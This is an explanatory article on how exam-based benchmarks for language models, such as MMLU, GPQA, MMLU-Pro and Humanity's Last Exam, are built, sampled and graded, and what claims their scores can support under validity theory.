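# Exam-based benchmarks for language-model reasoning: how they are built and what their scores show

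## What an exam-based benchmark is and what its score is used to claim

An exam-based benchmark is a fixed set of exam or course questions, with a grading rule, that researchers use to score language models. The questions come from university courses, licensing exams and textbooks, or from experts who write them for the benchmark. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training in answering people. AI companies publish the scores when they release a model, and many readers, and often researchers, take a higher score to mean better reasoning. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), researchers mostly report benchmark results as though these were the same thing as capabilities, so a model that scores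 well on mathematics problems is treated as having mathematical reasoning ability. The model may well have that ability, but showing that it does takes more evidence than the score.

### How a model sits an exam

The evaluator sends the model a question as text, sometimes with an image. The model produces an answer. A rule compares that answer with a stored key and awards a mark, and the evaluator averages the marks over all the questions. Here is an invented example from a first-year statistics course:

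> You toss a fair coin three times. What is the probability of exactly two heads?
> (A) 1/4  (B) 3/8  (C) 1/2  (D) 2/3
>
> The correct answer is B, which scores 1. Any other answer scores 0.

Three of the eight equally likely sequences contain exactly two heads, so B is right. The wrong options are called distractors, and good ones match mistakes people make. Here, 1/2 is the probability of *at least* two heads, and 1/4 is the probability of two heads in two tosses. A model whose reply ends with "the answer is B" gets a score of 1.

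Each scored question is an item. If an exam question has parts (a) and (b) with separate marks, it makes two items. The stored set from which the evaluator draws a test is the question bank. With *n* items and a mark *m* of 0 or 1 on each, the score is

score = (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ) / n

so a model with 150 right answers out of 200 scores 75%. On four-option items, blind guessing would earn about 25%, which makes 25% the practical zero of such a test.

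Without its options, the coin question becomes a short-answer item with the key 3/8. The rule must then also accept 0.375 and "three in eight". Evaluators often use a model grader for this, which is a second language model that decides whether the answer matches the key.

### From MMLU to Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known early benchmark of this kind is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). Before it, the standard tests for language models mostly covered linguistic skill and common sense, and models matched people on them within about a year of release. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) instead tested subjects that people have to study. Students collected 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects from free online sources, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing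 exam. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%. The evaluators counted as its answer whichever of the letters A to D it rated most probable as the next piece of text, rather than having it write out a reply. Crowd workers with no special training scored 34.5%. The often-repeated expert level of 89.8% is a rough estimate, for which Hendrycks and colleagues used the 95th percentile of real test-takers when that figure was available and an educated guess otherwise.

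MMLU was practical to assemble at that size because its questions came from free online sources. Models also train on web pages like these, so the questions are exposed to contamination, meaning that test questions or their answers appear in a model's training data.

GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) noted in *MMLU-Pro* that the leading models of the following year nearly all scored between 86% and 87%. GPT-4o gained one point on MMLU, although it had gained more than ten on a separate mathematics test. MMLU is saturated, meaning that leading models come so close to the highest achievable score that the test no longer separates them. That score can be below 100%, as it is on MMLU because of errors in the answer key.

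In 2024, Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a "Google-proof" set of questions designed to be hard to look up. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes how specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 four-option questions, which the makers then tried on skilled people from outside the field. With free use of the web and an average of more than half an hour per question, these outsiders scored 34%, while people who held or were working towards a PhD in the right field scored 65%. Most developers came to report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% at the time of release. One question moves a Diamond score by about half a percentage point.

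MMLU-Pro, released in June 2024, is a revised and harder version of MMLU. Wang and colleagues ran eight small models on the old questions and removed the 5,886 that more than four of them answered correctly. They added college-level science and mathematics problems from other collections, had GPT-4-Turbo write extra distractors to raise the usual number of options from four to ten, and had experts review the result. That left 12,032 questions. Having ten options lowered the expected score from guessing to about 10%, and the harder mix of questions spread the models' scores out again. GPT-4o led with 72.6%, nine points ahead of GPT-4-Turbo, compared with a one-point gap on MMLU. Letting GPT-4o write out its working before answering raised its score by 19%, while on MMLU the same practice tended to lower scores. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that the new questions need deliberate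 reasoning, but it is decent evidence only for the narrower claim that many of them take several steps.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in January 2025, when leading models were already scoring above 90% on MMLU. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, gathered 2,500 questions, some with images, from subject experts around the world. They tested every question on the best models of the day and rejected any that the models answered correctly. The remaining questions went through two stages of human review, and the organisers kept a further private set to check whether developers were fitting their models to the public one. *ReThinker* (2026) counts 24% multiple-choice and 76% short-answer items among the 2,158 text-only questions, with mathematics making up 45% of the total.

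Most early models scored below 10% on HLE, and people cited this as a measure of how far AI was from human experts. That interpretation is doubtful because the organisers had screened out questions that models of the time could answer, so those models would score very low whatever their general ability. Later models played no part in the screening, so their scores are easier to interpret.

Those scores rose quickly. *Watson &amp; Holmes* (February 2026) gives the top HLE result as about 38%. The 2025 paper presented HLE as "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". But the version published in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026), called it an expert-level benchmark in its abstract and dropped the word "final".

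The current version is HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently of their developers, reported on 27 October 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 60%. The questions changed between the earlier top score of 38% and this one, so the rise is not a clean measure of progress. The knowledge half is now the harder one for the leading models. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored 78% on reasoning, but 58% and 50% respectively on knowledge.

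The older tests are now mostly unused for evaluating frontier models. Artificial Analysis' methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and the original HLE as legacy evaluations. HLE-Diamond makes up 10% of the company's overall index, and most of the remaining weight goes to tasks such as changing real software or producing documents with tools. Other kinds of benchmark also become outdated this quickly. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) reviewed 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used for their models and found that at least one company's models had reached 80% on 27 of them. Of the other 25, 60% had appeared in 2025. The 80% threshold is a generous definition of saturation, since a test at that level can still separate models, but benchmarks are clearly being replaced quickly.

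### Five claims from one score

Evaluators cannot observe reasoning directly, so they infer it from answers. The ability a test is meant to measure is called the construct. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, quotes the definition of validity in the professional standards of the American education and psychology associations: "the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores". Under this definition, validity is a property of the interpretation, so the same test can be valid for one purpose and useless for another.

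Suppose a model gets 75% on 200 items from the statistics course. People use such a score to make any of the following claims, each of which goes further beyond the marks than the one before.

| Claim | What has to be true as well |
|---|---|
| 1. The model answered 75% of these items correctly. | The key is right, and the grading rule reads the answers properly. |
| 2. It would do about as well on this course's other questions. | The items are a fair and large enough sample of the course, and the model did not train on them. |
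| 3. It would do as well in other courses and institutions. | Scores hold up when the syllabus, the examiner and the style of question change. |
| 4. It reasons. | The items need reasoning, offer no easier route to the answer, and the mark reflects it. |
| 5. It can do work outside exams. | The work draws on what the exam tests, and whatever else it needs is also there. |

The fifth claim does not strictly need the fourth, since a model could do useful work largely from memory.

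The idea of laying out a score's meaning in steps like these comes from the testing theorist Michael Kane, whose *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990) treats the interpretation of a score as an argument. The "interpretive argument" is the chain of inferences and assumptions that leads from the score to a conclusion, and the "validity argument" is the case for believing that chain. Kane's example is an algebra test that a college uses to place new students in either calculus or a remedial course. The college assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the relevant algebra with reasonable consistency, and that the pass mark is set at the right level. It also assumes, probably without having thought about it, that the remedial course works and that the students who pass would gain little from taking it.

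Each of these assumptions is a separate factual claim, so each needs its own evidence. The college could show that its test is highly consistent and still not know whether the remedial course teaches anyone algebra. Kane expects arguments to fail more often because of doubtful or hidden assumptions than because of bad logic, and he warns that researchers who haven't stated their argument will collect whatever evidence is easiest to get. In AI, the easiest evidence to get is another table of models scored on the same items, which does very little to support claims 3 to 5.

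Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) extends the approach by making the use of a score an explicit part of the argument. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to his framework, lists four inferences: from performance to score, from score to performance across the test setting, from there to performance in the real world, and from there to a decision. The first two correspond to claims 1 and 2. Claim 3 and most of claim 5 are what Kane calls extrapolation. Claim 4 is what he called in 1990 a theory-based inference, because it explains the answers by something unobservable. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) apply the scheme to machine learning and adopt Kane's comparison of the argument to a bridge, in which one failed span can bring down the conclusion even if the others are sound. They propose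 stating the intended conclusion, listing the conditions it needs, looking for evidence for and against each condition, and then narrowing the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

Even claim 1 can be false. In MMLU-Pro, a script searches the model's reply for a phrase such as "answer is (B)", and if two searches find nothing, it picks an option at random. The model's score may therefore include a few marks for the script's random picks.

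Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that are together sufficient for claim 2: the test data are independent of the model, the items are independent draws from one population, and there are enough items. Contamination violates the first condition. The single-population requirement is hard to apply to a test like HLE, whose items were selected by a filter and do not represent any particular course. A university question bank based on a syllabus meets this requirement more easily, because one can say what population its items sample.

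A high average score on one kind of question does not show that a model can answer such questions consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 544 elementary prompts in families of four related ones. The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a family. Much of that drop is arithmetic, since four independent tries at 97% all succeed only about 89% of the time. The remaining failures were mostly in visual perception, so the result transfers poorly to a written exam.

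Claim 3 has a precedent in image recognition. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set in 2019, following the original method as closely as they could. Models did roughly 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same, and it also held on very different image collections. Deveci and Ataman found something similar for language models: scores on benchmarks of the same type tend to rise together, but are often lower on a new, harder benchmark. So "model A beats model B" probably holds at another university more reliably than "model A gets 75%" does. For exam questions, this remains a conjecture until someone tests it on a second institution's exams.

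The claim about reasoning is the hardest to support, because a model can reach a right answer in several ways. The coin question is common in textbooks, so a model may have seen its answer, 3/8, many times. If the question asked for exactly two heads in seven tosses, the model would be much less likely to recall the answer, 21/128, from memory. The mark can also miss correct reasoning. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model solves a word problem about two daughters planting flowers. Every step is correct and the working reaches 5 flowers each, but the model then states a final answer of 6, so a rule that checks only the final answer gives the solution zero.

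A single score also combines different abilities. Wang and colleagues examined 120 of GPT-4o's mistakes on MMLU-Pro and attributed 39% to flawed reasoning, 35% to missing subject knowledge and 12% to calculation errors. GPT-4o is an old model and the proportions will have shifted, but any exam that asks people to apply what they have learned tests a mixture of abilities. Two models that both score 75% could therefore have different weaknesses. Reporting scores on reasoning and knowledge items separately, as HLE-Diamond does, helps if the items are sorted correctly.

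Phan and colleagues claimed only that a high HLE score would suggest expert-level ability on closed-ended academic questions. Many readers also take it as evidence of ability at work outside exams. In the October 2026 results from Artificial Analysis, however, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, far behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 68%, but came first of all the models tested on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks that a model carries out through a computer's command line. A buyer who wanted command-line work done and chose by exam score would have passed over the model with the best result. This is only one model on one set of tasks, and Opus 5.5 led the index as a whole, so the result does not show that exam scores and practical ability are unrelated.

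## Choosing where the questions come from

The source of the questions determines which course or profession a test can represent. It also affects how likely the questions are to be in a model's training data and how much checking the answer key needs. The table compares the six usual sources, and its cost ratings are relative judgements.

| Source | Cost | Realism | Secrecy | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
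| Past papers | Low, apart from cleaning and translation | High, since real students sat them | Poor once they are online | Good where an official key exists, but older papers often have none |
| Internal course banks | Staff time and permissions | High for that course | Good if the staff never posted them | The teacher's own, of uneven completeness |
| Licensing exams | Low for released papers; live ones are hard to get | High for entry to the profession | Poor for released papers, good for live ones | Usually strong |
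| Textbook problems | Low | Moderate, and often easier than an exam | Poor | Worked solutions, with some misprints |
| Newly written items | High | Depends on the writers | Best, until publication | Needs a second expert |
| Model-written items | Very low to draft, higher to check | Uncertain | New wording, often familiar content | Weakest |

Past exams are a source of questions, but they may not come with solutions. For *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures*, Gabay, Maoz and colleagues (2026) gathered 883 questions from 57 exams that Tel Aviv University set between 2001 and 2018. Only 552 had solutions. The team set aside 175 open questions, for which students compose their own answers, and drew 200 at random from the remaining 377. GPT-4 translated the questions from Hebrew, and the team briefly checked the translations by hand.

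National exams tend to come with an official answer key, which saves some of this work. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams*, Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad (2026) took 440 four-option questions from the 2024 and 2025 exams in electrical and computer engineering. They still had to leave out seven whose wording or figure was too unclear to settle on one right option.

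Exam answer keys can also be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests statistical reasoning, rechecked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam, so a perfect solver would have lost eight percentage points on that part. The check takes little effort and is worth copying, but it catches a wrong key only when nearly all the models give a different answer, and its corrections will mostly raise scores.

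Licensing exams interest people outside universities because they determine who may practise. Results differ a lot between exams, even within one trade, so a claim that a model passes licensing exams applies only to the exams it was tested on. In *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 100% on one certification exam and 60% on another. Scores on essay-based licensing exams also vary between models. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), eight models scored between 8 and 20 out of 30 on essays from the Thai bar exam.

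Textbook problems have worked solutions, but both are often online, and many of the problems are easier than anything in the exam. In late 2024, a thermodynamics group in Kaiserslautern, Germany, tested models on two sets of textbook-style problems. *Superstudent intelligence in thermodynamics* (Loubet, Zittlau and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 earned 89% of the points on the simple set and 48% on an advanced set closer to the group's own exam.

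Newly written items are the safest against memorisation, as long as they stay private. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* notes that the makers of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, have kept theirs unpublished. Writing such items takes a lot of expert time. A benchmark builder who works at a university can save that time by waiting for the next exam, since teachers write new questions every year anyway. The Kaiserslautern group gave a model the exam a few days after the students had sat it.

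When a model writes the questions, people check them instead of drafting them. In *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025), teachers typically had to generate at least 15 multiple-choice questions to get five good ones, and some of the rejects had no correct option. Newer models probably produce fewer unusable questions. But the model also writes the answer key, so a person still has to solve each question independently.

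These differences affect scores. In *BenchMarker* (2026), ten models did better on contaminated multiple-choice items and worse on items that broke two or more rules of good question writing. For a claim about a particular course, an unpublished question bank or a new exam is usually the best source, and past papers are reasonable for a pilot.

### The EPFL study of 50 courses

EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, provides a well-documented example of an internal bank. In *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?*, Borges, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) asked how much of a degree a student could pass by handing in a chatbot's answers. The student could pass whether the chatbot reasoned or remembered the answers, so the study is stronger evidence about cheating than about reasoning.

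Teaching staff volunteered material from earlier years' exams, assignments and exercise sessions. The team extracted the questions and answers and put them into one format. Where several questions shared an introduction, they copied it into each question so that each could stand alone. They then removed duplicates, questions that lacked their text or a solution, and questions that needed a diagram, image or plot.

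About 57% of the material failed to qualify, leaving 5,579 questions from a starting collection of roughly 13,000. Borges and colleagues mention the loss in the same passage as the exclusion of figures, which may well account for most of it. They don't give a count for each filter, so readers can't tell how many questions were excluded for lacking solutions.

Of the questions kept, 3,460 (62%) were multiple choice and 2,119 (38%) were open. About 70% were in English and the rest in French. Courses contributed very unequally. One computer science course supplied 676 of the multiple-choice questions and one physics course supplied 478 of the open ones, while two online life-science courses had a single open question each. An average over the whole bank therefore gives more weight to the courses with the most questions, which a builder has to deal with when sampling.

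The 50 courses belonged to nine bachelor's, master's and online programmes. The team reports that they covered 33% to 66% of each programme's required courses, although its own list includes only 8 of 26 for the physics bachelor's, slightly below that range. GPT-4 reached 50% in every physics bachelor's course tested, but the team did not test the programme's other 18 required courses.

The team put each question to GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 using eight prompting methods. In some, they asked directly for an answer, in one case after showing a worked example. In others, they told the model to reason step by step first, or to criticise its own draft and revise it. GPT-4 itself graded the open answers, giving each a mark of 1, 0.66, 0.33 or 0. Because these answers could earn partial credit, the "percentage correct" is partly an average mark.

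| How the team counted GPT-4's answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain question, one answer | 55.9% |
| Reasoning step by step, one answer | 65.1% |
| Most frequent result over eight prompts | 65.8% |
| Best result from any of the eight | 85.1% |

Most of the gain over the plain question came from having the model reason before answering, and the vote over eight prompts added less than a point. The 85.1% describes a student who can always recognise the right answer among eight attempts. It needs careful reading, because eight tries help even someone who knows nothing. On a four-option question, eight independent blind guesses include the right option with probability

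1 − (3/4)⁸ ≈ 0.90

GPT-4's eight answers were far from independent guesses, so this doesn't fully explain the result. But the "any prompt" figure is weak evidence of what the model can do alone, especially on the multiple-choice part.

With a pass mark of 50%, GPT-4 passed between 80% and 100% of the tested courses in each programme. With a pass mark of 70%, it passed between 27% and 57%. These results are based only on the questions in the bank and leave out the projects and labs that counted towards many students' grades.

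### Newer models on course exams

GPT-4 was the leading public model in late 2023, so the EPFL percentages are best read as a record of 2023–24. In April 2025, Loubet and colleagues gave OpenAI's reasoning model o3 the unaltered Kaiserslautern thermodynamics exam, including the diagrams to read and plots to draw, and graded its answers by hand, as they did the students'. Of the 90 students, 58% failed and one got an A. In each of three separate runs, o3 scored above 90%, higher than any student. Months earlier, GPT-4o had scored 55% on the group's advanced problems, which were easier than the exam and had no graphics.

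Results were weaker on a different set of questions on the same subject. In *From Canonical to Complex*, Geißler, Bien and colleagues (2025) tested that year's leading models on 50 undergraduate thermodynamics questions, and the best score was 82%. On questions that required reading an image, models often did no better than guessing. The two tests also used different models and marking, so neither score is a general measure of AI's ability in thermodynamics.

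Scores on law exams have similarly risen and may now be levelling off. At the University of Maryland, professors graded models on the same curve as their students. TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025) reports that GPT-4-turbo's answers would have earned grades from D to B+, while o3's in spring 2025 earned B to A+. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 earned B+ to A+ a year later, with no clear gain over o3. The professors warn that differences across a handful of exams may be only noise. The curve also stops at A+, so it can show little further improvement.

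By August 2026 a committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had concluded that AI could give credible or reasonable responses to "almost any written assignment" in its undergraduate curriculum, Higher Ed Dive reported. This is a judgement by teaching staff, and a credible response need not be correct. Still, the conclusion goes further than the EPFL worry. It covers only written assignments, and much of a degree involves other kinds of work.

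### What gets left out, and which way it moves the score

A marking script has to compare each answer with a key, which is easy when the answer is an option letter or a number. It is harder with a proof, which can take many valid forms, or a design problem, which may have no single right answer. Lab work requires handling equipment, an oral defence depends on the examiner's follow-up questions, and a long project earns marks for decisions made over weeks. Automatically marked tests tend to leave out all of this work, so claims based on their scores must be narrower. For instance, the score on a mathematics test without proofs can show that a model gets the answers to a course's calculations, but not that it can do the course's mathematics.

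The effect of dropping figures is the easiest to measure. In the Iranian exams, 39.5% of the retained questions depended on a figure. Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad ran four models on the full set in October 2025, and web search may have been switched on.

| Model | Text only | With a figure | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84% | 73% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% | 72% | 78% |
| Grok 4 | 82% | 56% | 72% |
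| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83% | 54% | 71% |

Keeping only the text questions would have raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by more than 11 points and GPT-5's by about 4, and the four models would have looked nearly equal. It would also have removed more questions from some subjects than from others. All 38 electronics questions had a figure, so a text-only version would have been presented as a test of electrical engineering but contained no electronics. Borges and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out figures probably raised their scores too.

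Dropping open questions also tends to raise the raw score, but guessing accounts for some of that. On the Tel Aviv exams, GPT-4o got 57% on multiple-choice questions and 47% on short questions without options. Blind guessing would have earned 28% on the multiple-choice part. If we assume that the model either knew the answer or guessed blindly, it knew

(0.57 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28) ≈ 0.40

or about 40%, which is below its score on the short questions. The assumption is crude and the short-question sample was small, so I would not conclude that the short questions were easier. The ten-point gap just isn't good evidence that they were harder.

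A benchmark builder can also keep a question but drop part of the task. Of the 552 Tel Aviv questions with solutions, 253 asked students to choose an option and briefly explain the choice. Gabay and colleagues marked only the option, so a model that chose correctly for a bad reason got full credit. The Kaiserslautern exam gives most of its points for analysing the problem and combining the right equations, and a student could in principle get an A without calculating any numbers. A script that checked only the final numbers would miss the work that earns most of the points.

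Marking rules can have a similar effect. Some EPFL courses deduct marks for wrong multiple-choice answers, whereas the study gave them zero. A model that always answers does better under the study's rule than it would in those courses.

Other exclusions lower the score. Removing questions that are easy to find online has this effect because models tend to do well on them. Removing every question that current models can answer, as Humanity's Last Exam did, lowers the score by design. A filter that removed mostly coding questions would have lowered GPT-4's results at EPFL, since Borges and colleagues found the model strong on code and text and weak on mathematical derivations. Excluding questions that lack solutions could move the score either way, because teachers may skip writing up the easy ones or never get round to the hard ones.

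Some of these exclusions are now avoidable, because hard-to-mark answers are less of an obstacle than they were in 2023. *The Lazy Student’s Dream* (Puthumanaillam, Bretl and Ornik) tested ChatGPT on 115 pieces of work from a control-systems course, including programming tasks and long-form writing. The people who set the questions can also share the marking. In *Empirical assessment of ChatGPT’s answering capabilities in natural science and engineering*, 198 staff at Delft University of Technology each supplied three questions and judged ChatGPT's answers themselves. This kept open-ended questions in with little work per person, although 198 markers will not all be equally strict. Model graders have also improved. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) found that the stronger ones marked exam answers about as consistently as people did, but warned that each new exam needs its own check.

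### A record to publish with the test

Benchmark builders who can't avoid exclusions can still count them. The record below is for the invented statistics course, in which the final exam is worth 60% of the marks, weekly problem sheets 10% and a data-analysis project 30%.

| Stage | Items | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Collected from three years of exams and problem sheets | 400 | – |
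| Dropped as duplicates | 30 | Small |
| Dropped for lack of a solution | 50 | Unknown |
| Dropped because they need a figure | 60 | Raises it |
| Dropped because they have no single checkable answer | 60 | Probably raises it |
| Kept | 200 | – |
| Never collected: the project | – | Unknown |

The record should include the order of the filters, because a question with neither a solution nor a readable figure is counted under whichever filter comes first. It should also list the dropped questions where practical. Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad listed all seven of the questions they dropped, so readers can work out how much those questions could have changed the score. GPT-5 scored 79.9% on the 433 questions kept. On the full 440, it would have scored 78.6% if it had got all seven dropped questions wrong and 80.2% if it had got them all right.

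The last entry is the share of the course's marks that the kept items represent. The builder adds up the marks those items carried in the original papers and averages over the years. Suppose they carried 42 of the exam's 60 marks and 6 of the problem sheets' 10, which makes 48% of the course. If *s* is that share and *p* is the model's score on it, weighted by marks, then its mark for the whole course lies somewhere between

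*s* × *p*  and  *s* × *p* + (1 − *s*)

The lower end of the range is the mark the model would get if it earned nothing on the missing work, and the upper end is the mark if it earned everything. With *s* = 0.48 and *p* = 0.75, the range runs from 36% to 88%, so a model that scores 75% on the test could either pass or fail the course at a pass mark of 50%. Putting the figure questions back or asking the course staff to mark the open ones would narrow that range, but adding more multiple-choice questions on the same material would not.

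## Sampling questions across the syllabus

An exam tests only a sample of its syllabus. If a course has twelve sections and a paper has six questions, each on a single section, the paper leaves at least six sections untested. A benchmark built from past papers is drawn from a sample of such exams, so it can cover the course unevenly even if no questions have been excluded.

Collecting several years of papers improves coverage but can still leave gaps. Suppose examiners picked six of the twelve sections at random each year. Each section would be absent from a given paper with probability 1/2 and from three papers in a row with probability 1/8, so a three-year bank would lack 1.5 sections on average. Real examiners favour some topics, so the gaps last longer. *Analysis of Physiology Theory Question Papers for Competency-Based Medical Education Implementation*, a pilot study in the Indian state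 of Gujarat, found that coverage differed between universities and that several topics got little or no attention.

Teachers can leave some topics off an exam because students don't know what will come up and have to study the whole course. Nobody can assume a model has prepared this way. If an exam covers six of a syllabus's twelve sections, a model's answers are therefore probably weaker evidence about the other six than a student's would be.

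### Building a test blueprint

A builder can control the mix of questions with a test blueprint, a table that sets how many items, or what share of marks, each topic and question type receives. The builder draws it up before choosing items, so that the proportions reflect the syllabus rather than the contents of the question bank. *Classroom Test Construction* (Fives and DiDonato-Barnes, 2013) explains the method for school teachers, and it applies to benchmarks almost unchanged.

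The builder lists the sections of the course and gives each a weight. In Fives and DiDonato-Barnes' example, a history teacher has spent 150 minutes on twelve objectives and wants a ten-item test. An objective that took 15 minutes, or 10% of the time, gets one item. An objective that took 10 minutes gets 0.67 of an item, which the teacher rounds up to one, and an objective that took 5 minutes gets 0.33, which the teacher rounds down to zero. Two of the twelve objectives, including one on Benjamin Franklin's contributions to Philadelphia, go untested, which is reasonable for so short a test.

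Exams in professional education also commonly weight subjects by teaching time. *Bridging the theory-practice gap in laboratory medicine* describes a 100-point exam in which four subjects that each took 20% of the teaching hours got 20 points each, and two that each took 10% got 10 points each. *Applying Progress Testing to Undergraduate Periodontal Courses* describes a 30-item dental test with eight items on the treatment of periodontal disease. Its blueprint has 20 cells, and seven are empty, which readers can see and object to.

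Other ways of weighting topics suit other claims. Marks from past papers are a better basis for claims about passing the exam, although they reproduce the examiners' preference for certain topics. Counting learning outcomes, the syllabus's statements of what students should be able to do, is easy but favours the sections described in most detail. For a licensing exam, a topic's importance in practice may matter more than the time spent teaching it. *The pearls and pitfalls of setting high-quality multiple choice questions* suggests multiplying how often a condition occurs by how much it matters for health, and allocating items in proportion to the product.

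Equal weights are simple, but they need to be justified like any other weights. According to *Absence of item origin bias on a Brazilian interinstitutional Progress Test examination*, nine Brazilian medical schools at first split their joint exam evenly among six areas. This left the areas out of balance and the scores unreliable, so the schools changed the blueprint. Internal medicine now has 28.3% of the items.

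Next, the builder divides each section by cognitive level, the kind of thinking an item requires. Fives and DiDonato-Barnes use only two levels, because finer sorting is difficult and teachers have little time for it. The lower level covers recall and comprehension, and the higher covers application, analysis and evaluation. Multiple-choice items can test either level. One of theirs asks what kind of colony Maryland was (a refuge for Roman Catholics), which is recall. Another asks which of four people would most want to settle there, so the student has to apply that fact to pick the Catholic from southern England.

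A question's level depends on what the student has been taught. "Describe four causes of the Civil War" requires only recall from a class that memorised a list of four, though it looks demanding. Evaluators seldom know what a model has memorised, so an item's label, which describes what the item requires of students, may not describe how a model answers it.

The number of items in each cell is the length of the test times the section's weight times the share for that level, rounded so that the totals add up. Here is a blueprint for an invented physics course with 60 teaching hours. The test has 100 items, 30% of them at the lower level.

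| Section | Hours | Weight | Lower-level items | Higher-level items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics | 18 | 30% | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Electricity and magnetism | 15 | 25% | 8 | 17 | 25 |
| Waves | 12 | 20% | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Heat | 9 | 15% | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| Modern physics | 6 | 10% | 3 | 7 | 10 |

The builder then compares the blueprint with the bank and fills the gaps. Suppose the bank has only ten modern physics items, and eight of them test recall. The bank has enough to fill the three lower-level places but only two of the seven higher-level ones, so someone has to write five new items. Using the five spare recall items instead would keep the section's total at ten, but eight of those ten questions would then test recall.

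A large question bank doesn't guarantee that every cell in the blueprint can be filled. *Development of a competency-based formative progress test with student-generated MCQs* describes a German medical test with a 144-question blueprint. Students produced 207 reviewed questions, but these filled only 118 of the 144 places because very few dealt with scientific skills. Instructors supplied the other 26 questions.

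An item can also be in the right cell but not test what its standard requires. For *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science*, Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues (2026) had a model write items for 12 areas of US school science at three cognitive levels, aiming for about 33 per cell. A former science teacher on the team checked 240 items and judged that 236 matched their standard. One of the mismatched items was written for a standard that requires students to plan and carry out an investigation of how feedback keeps the body stable, but it only asked for the difference between positive and negative feedback.

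The same teacher found no graphs or data to interpret among the 240 items, although some of the standards call for such work. Schroeder and colleagues had filled every cell of their grid, but it had no row for these practices. Benchmark builders should therefore check the finished items against the syllabus as well as the blueprint.

### Drawing the items

The builder still has to choose which items go into the test, and the method of choosing limits what the score can represent.

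| Method | How the builder chooses | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Convenience | Takes the exams or datasets that are easiest to get | Performance on those questions; anything wider is an assumption |
| Random | Draws from the whole bank by chance | The bank average, including any imbalance in the bank |
| Stratified | Divides the bank into sections and draws a set number from each by chance | Each section's score, and a total with whatever weights the builder chooses |
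| Criterion | Keeps the items that meet a stated rule, such as having a solution | Performance on questions that meet the rule |

Builders often combine these methods. Gabay and colleagues applied selection criteria to their own university's exam questions, then drew 200 test questions at random from the 377 that were eligible. The random draw makes the test a fair sample of the eligible questions, but it can't correct for the topics the examiners favoured. Among the eligible questions, 127 involve complexity analysis (how an algorithm's running time grows) and only 7 involve a data structure called the suffix tree.

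*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on what builders do. It reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences and found that 38.2% used human exams or other existing sources. Convenience sampling was the only method in 12.3% of the benchmarks and part of the strategy in 27.0%. The paper does not make clear whether the 27.0% includes the 12.3%, so the share using convenience sampling is between 27% and 39%.

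Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling, though in one passage Bean and colleagues give the same figure for random and stratified sampling together. Criterion sampling was more common, at 46.2%. The most common method, at 55.2%, was what they call targeted sampling, in which the builder defines the range of possible tasks and deliberately picks items within it, for example by working from a blueprint. The percentages add up to more than 100% because many benchmarks use more than one method.

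These figures are approximate. Two reviewers separately coded a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The review also stops at 2024 and omits benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. It is still good evidence that most builders make little use of random sampling when choosing items.

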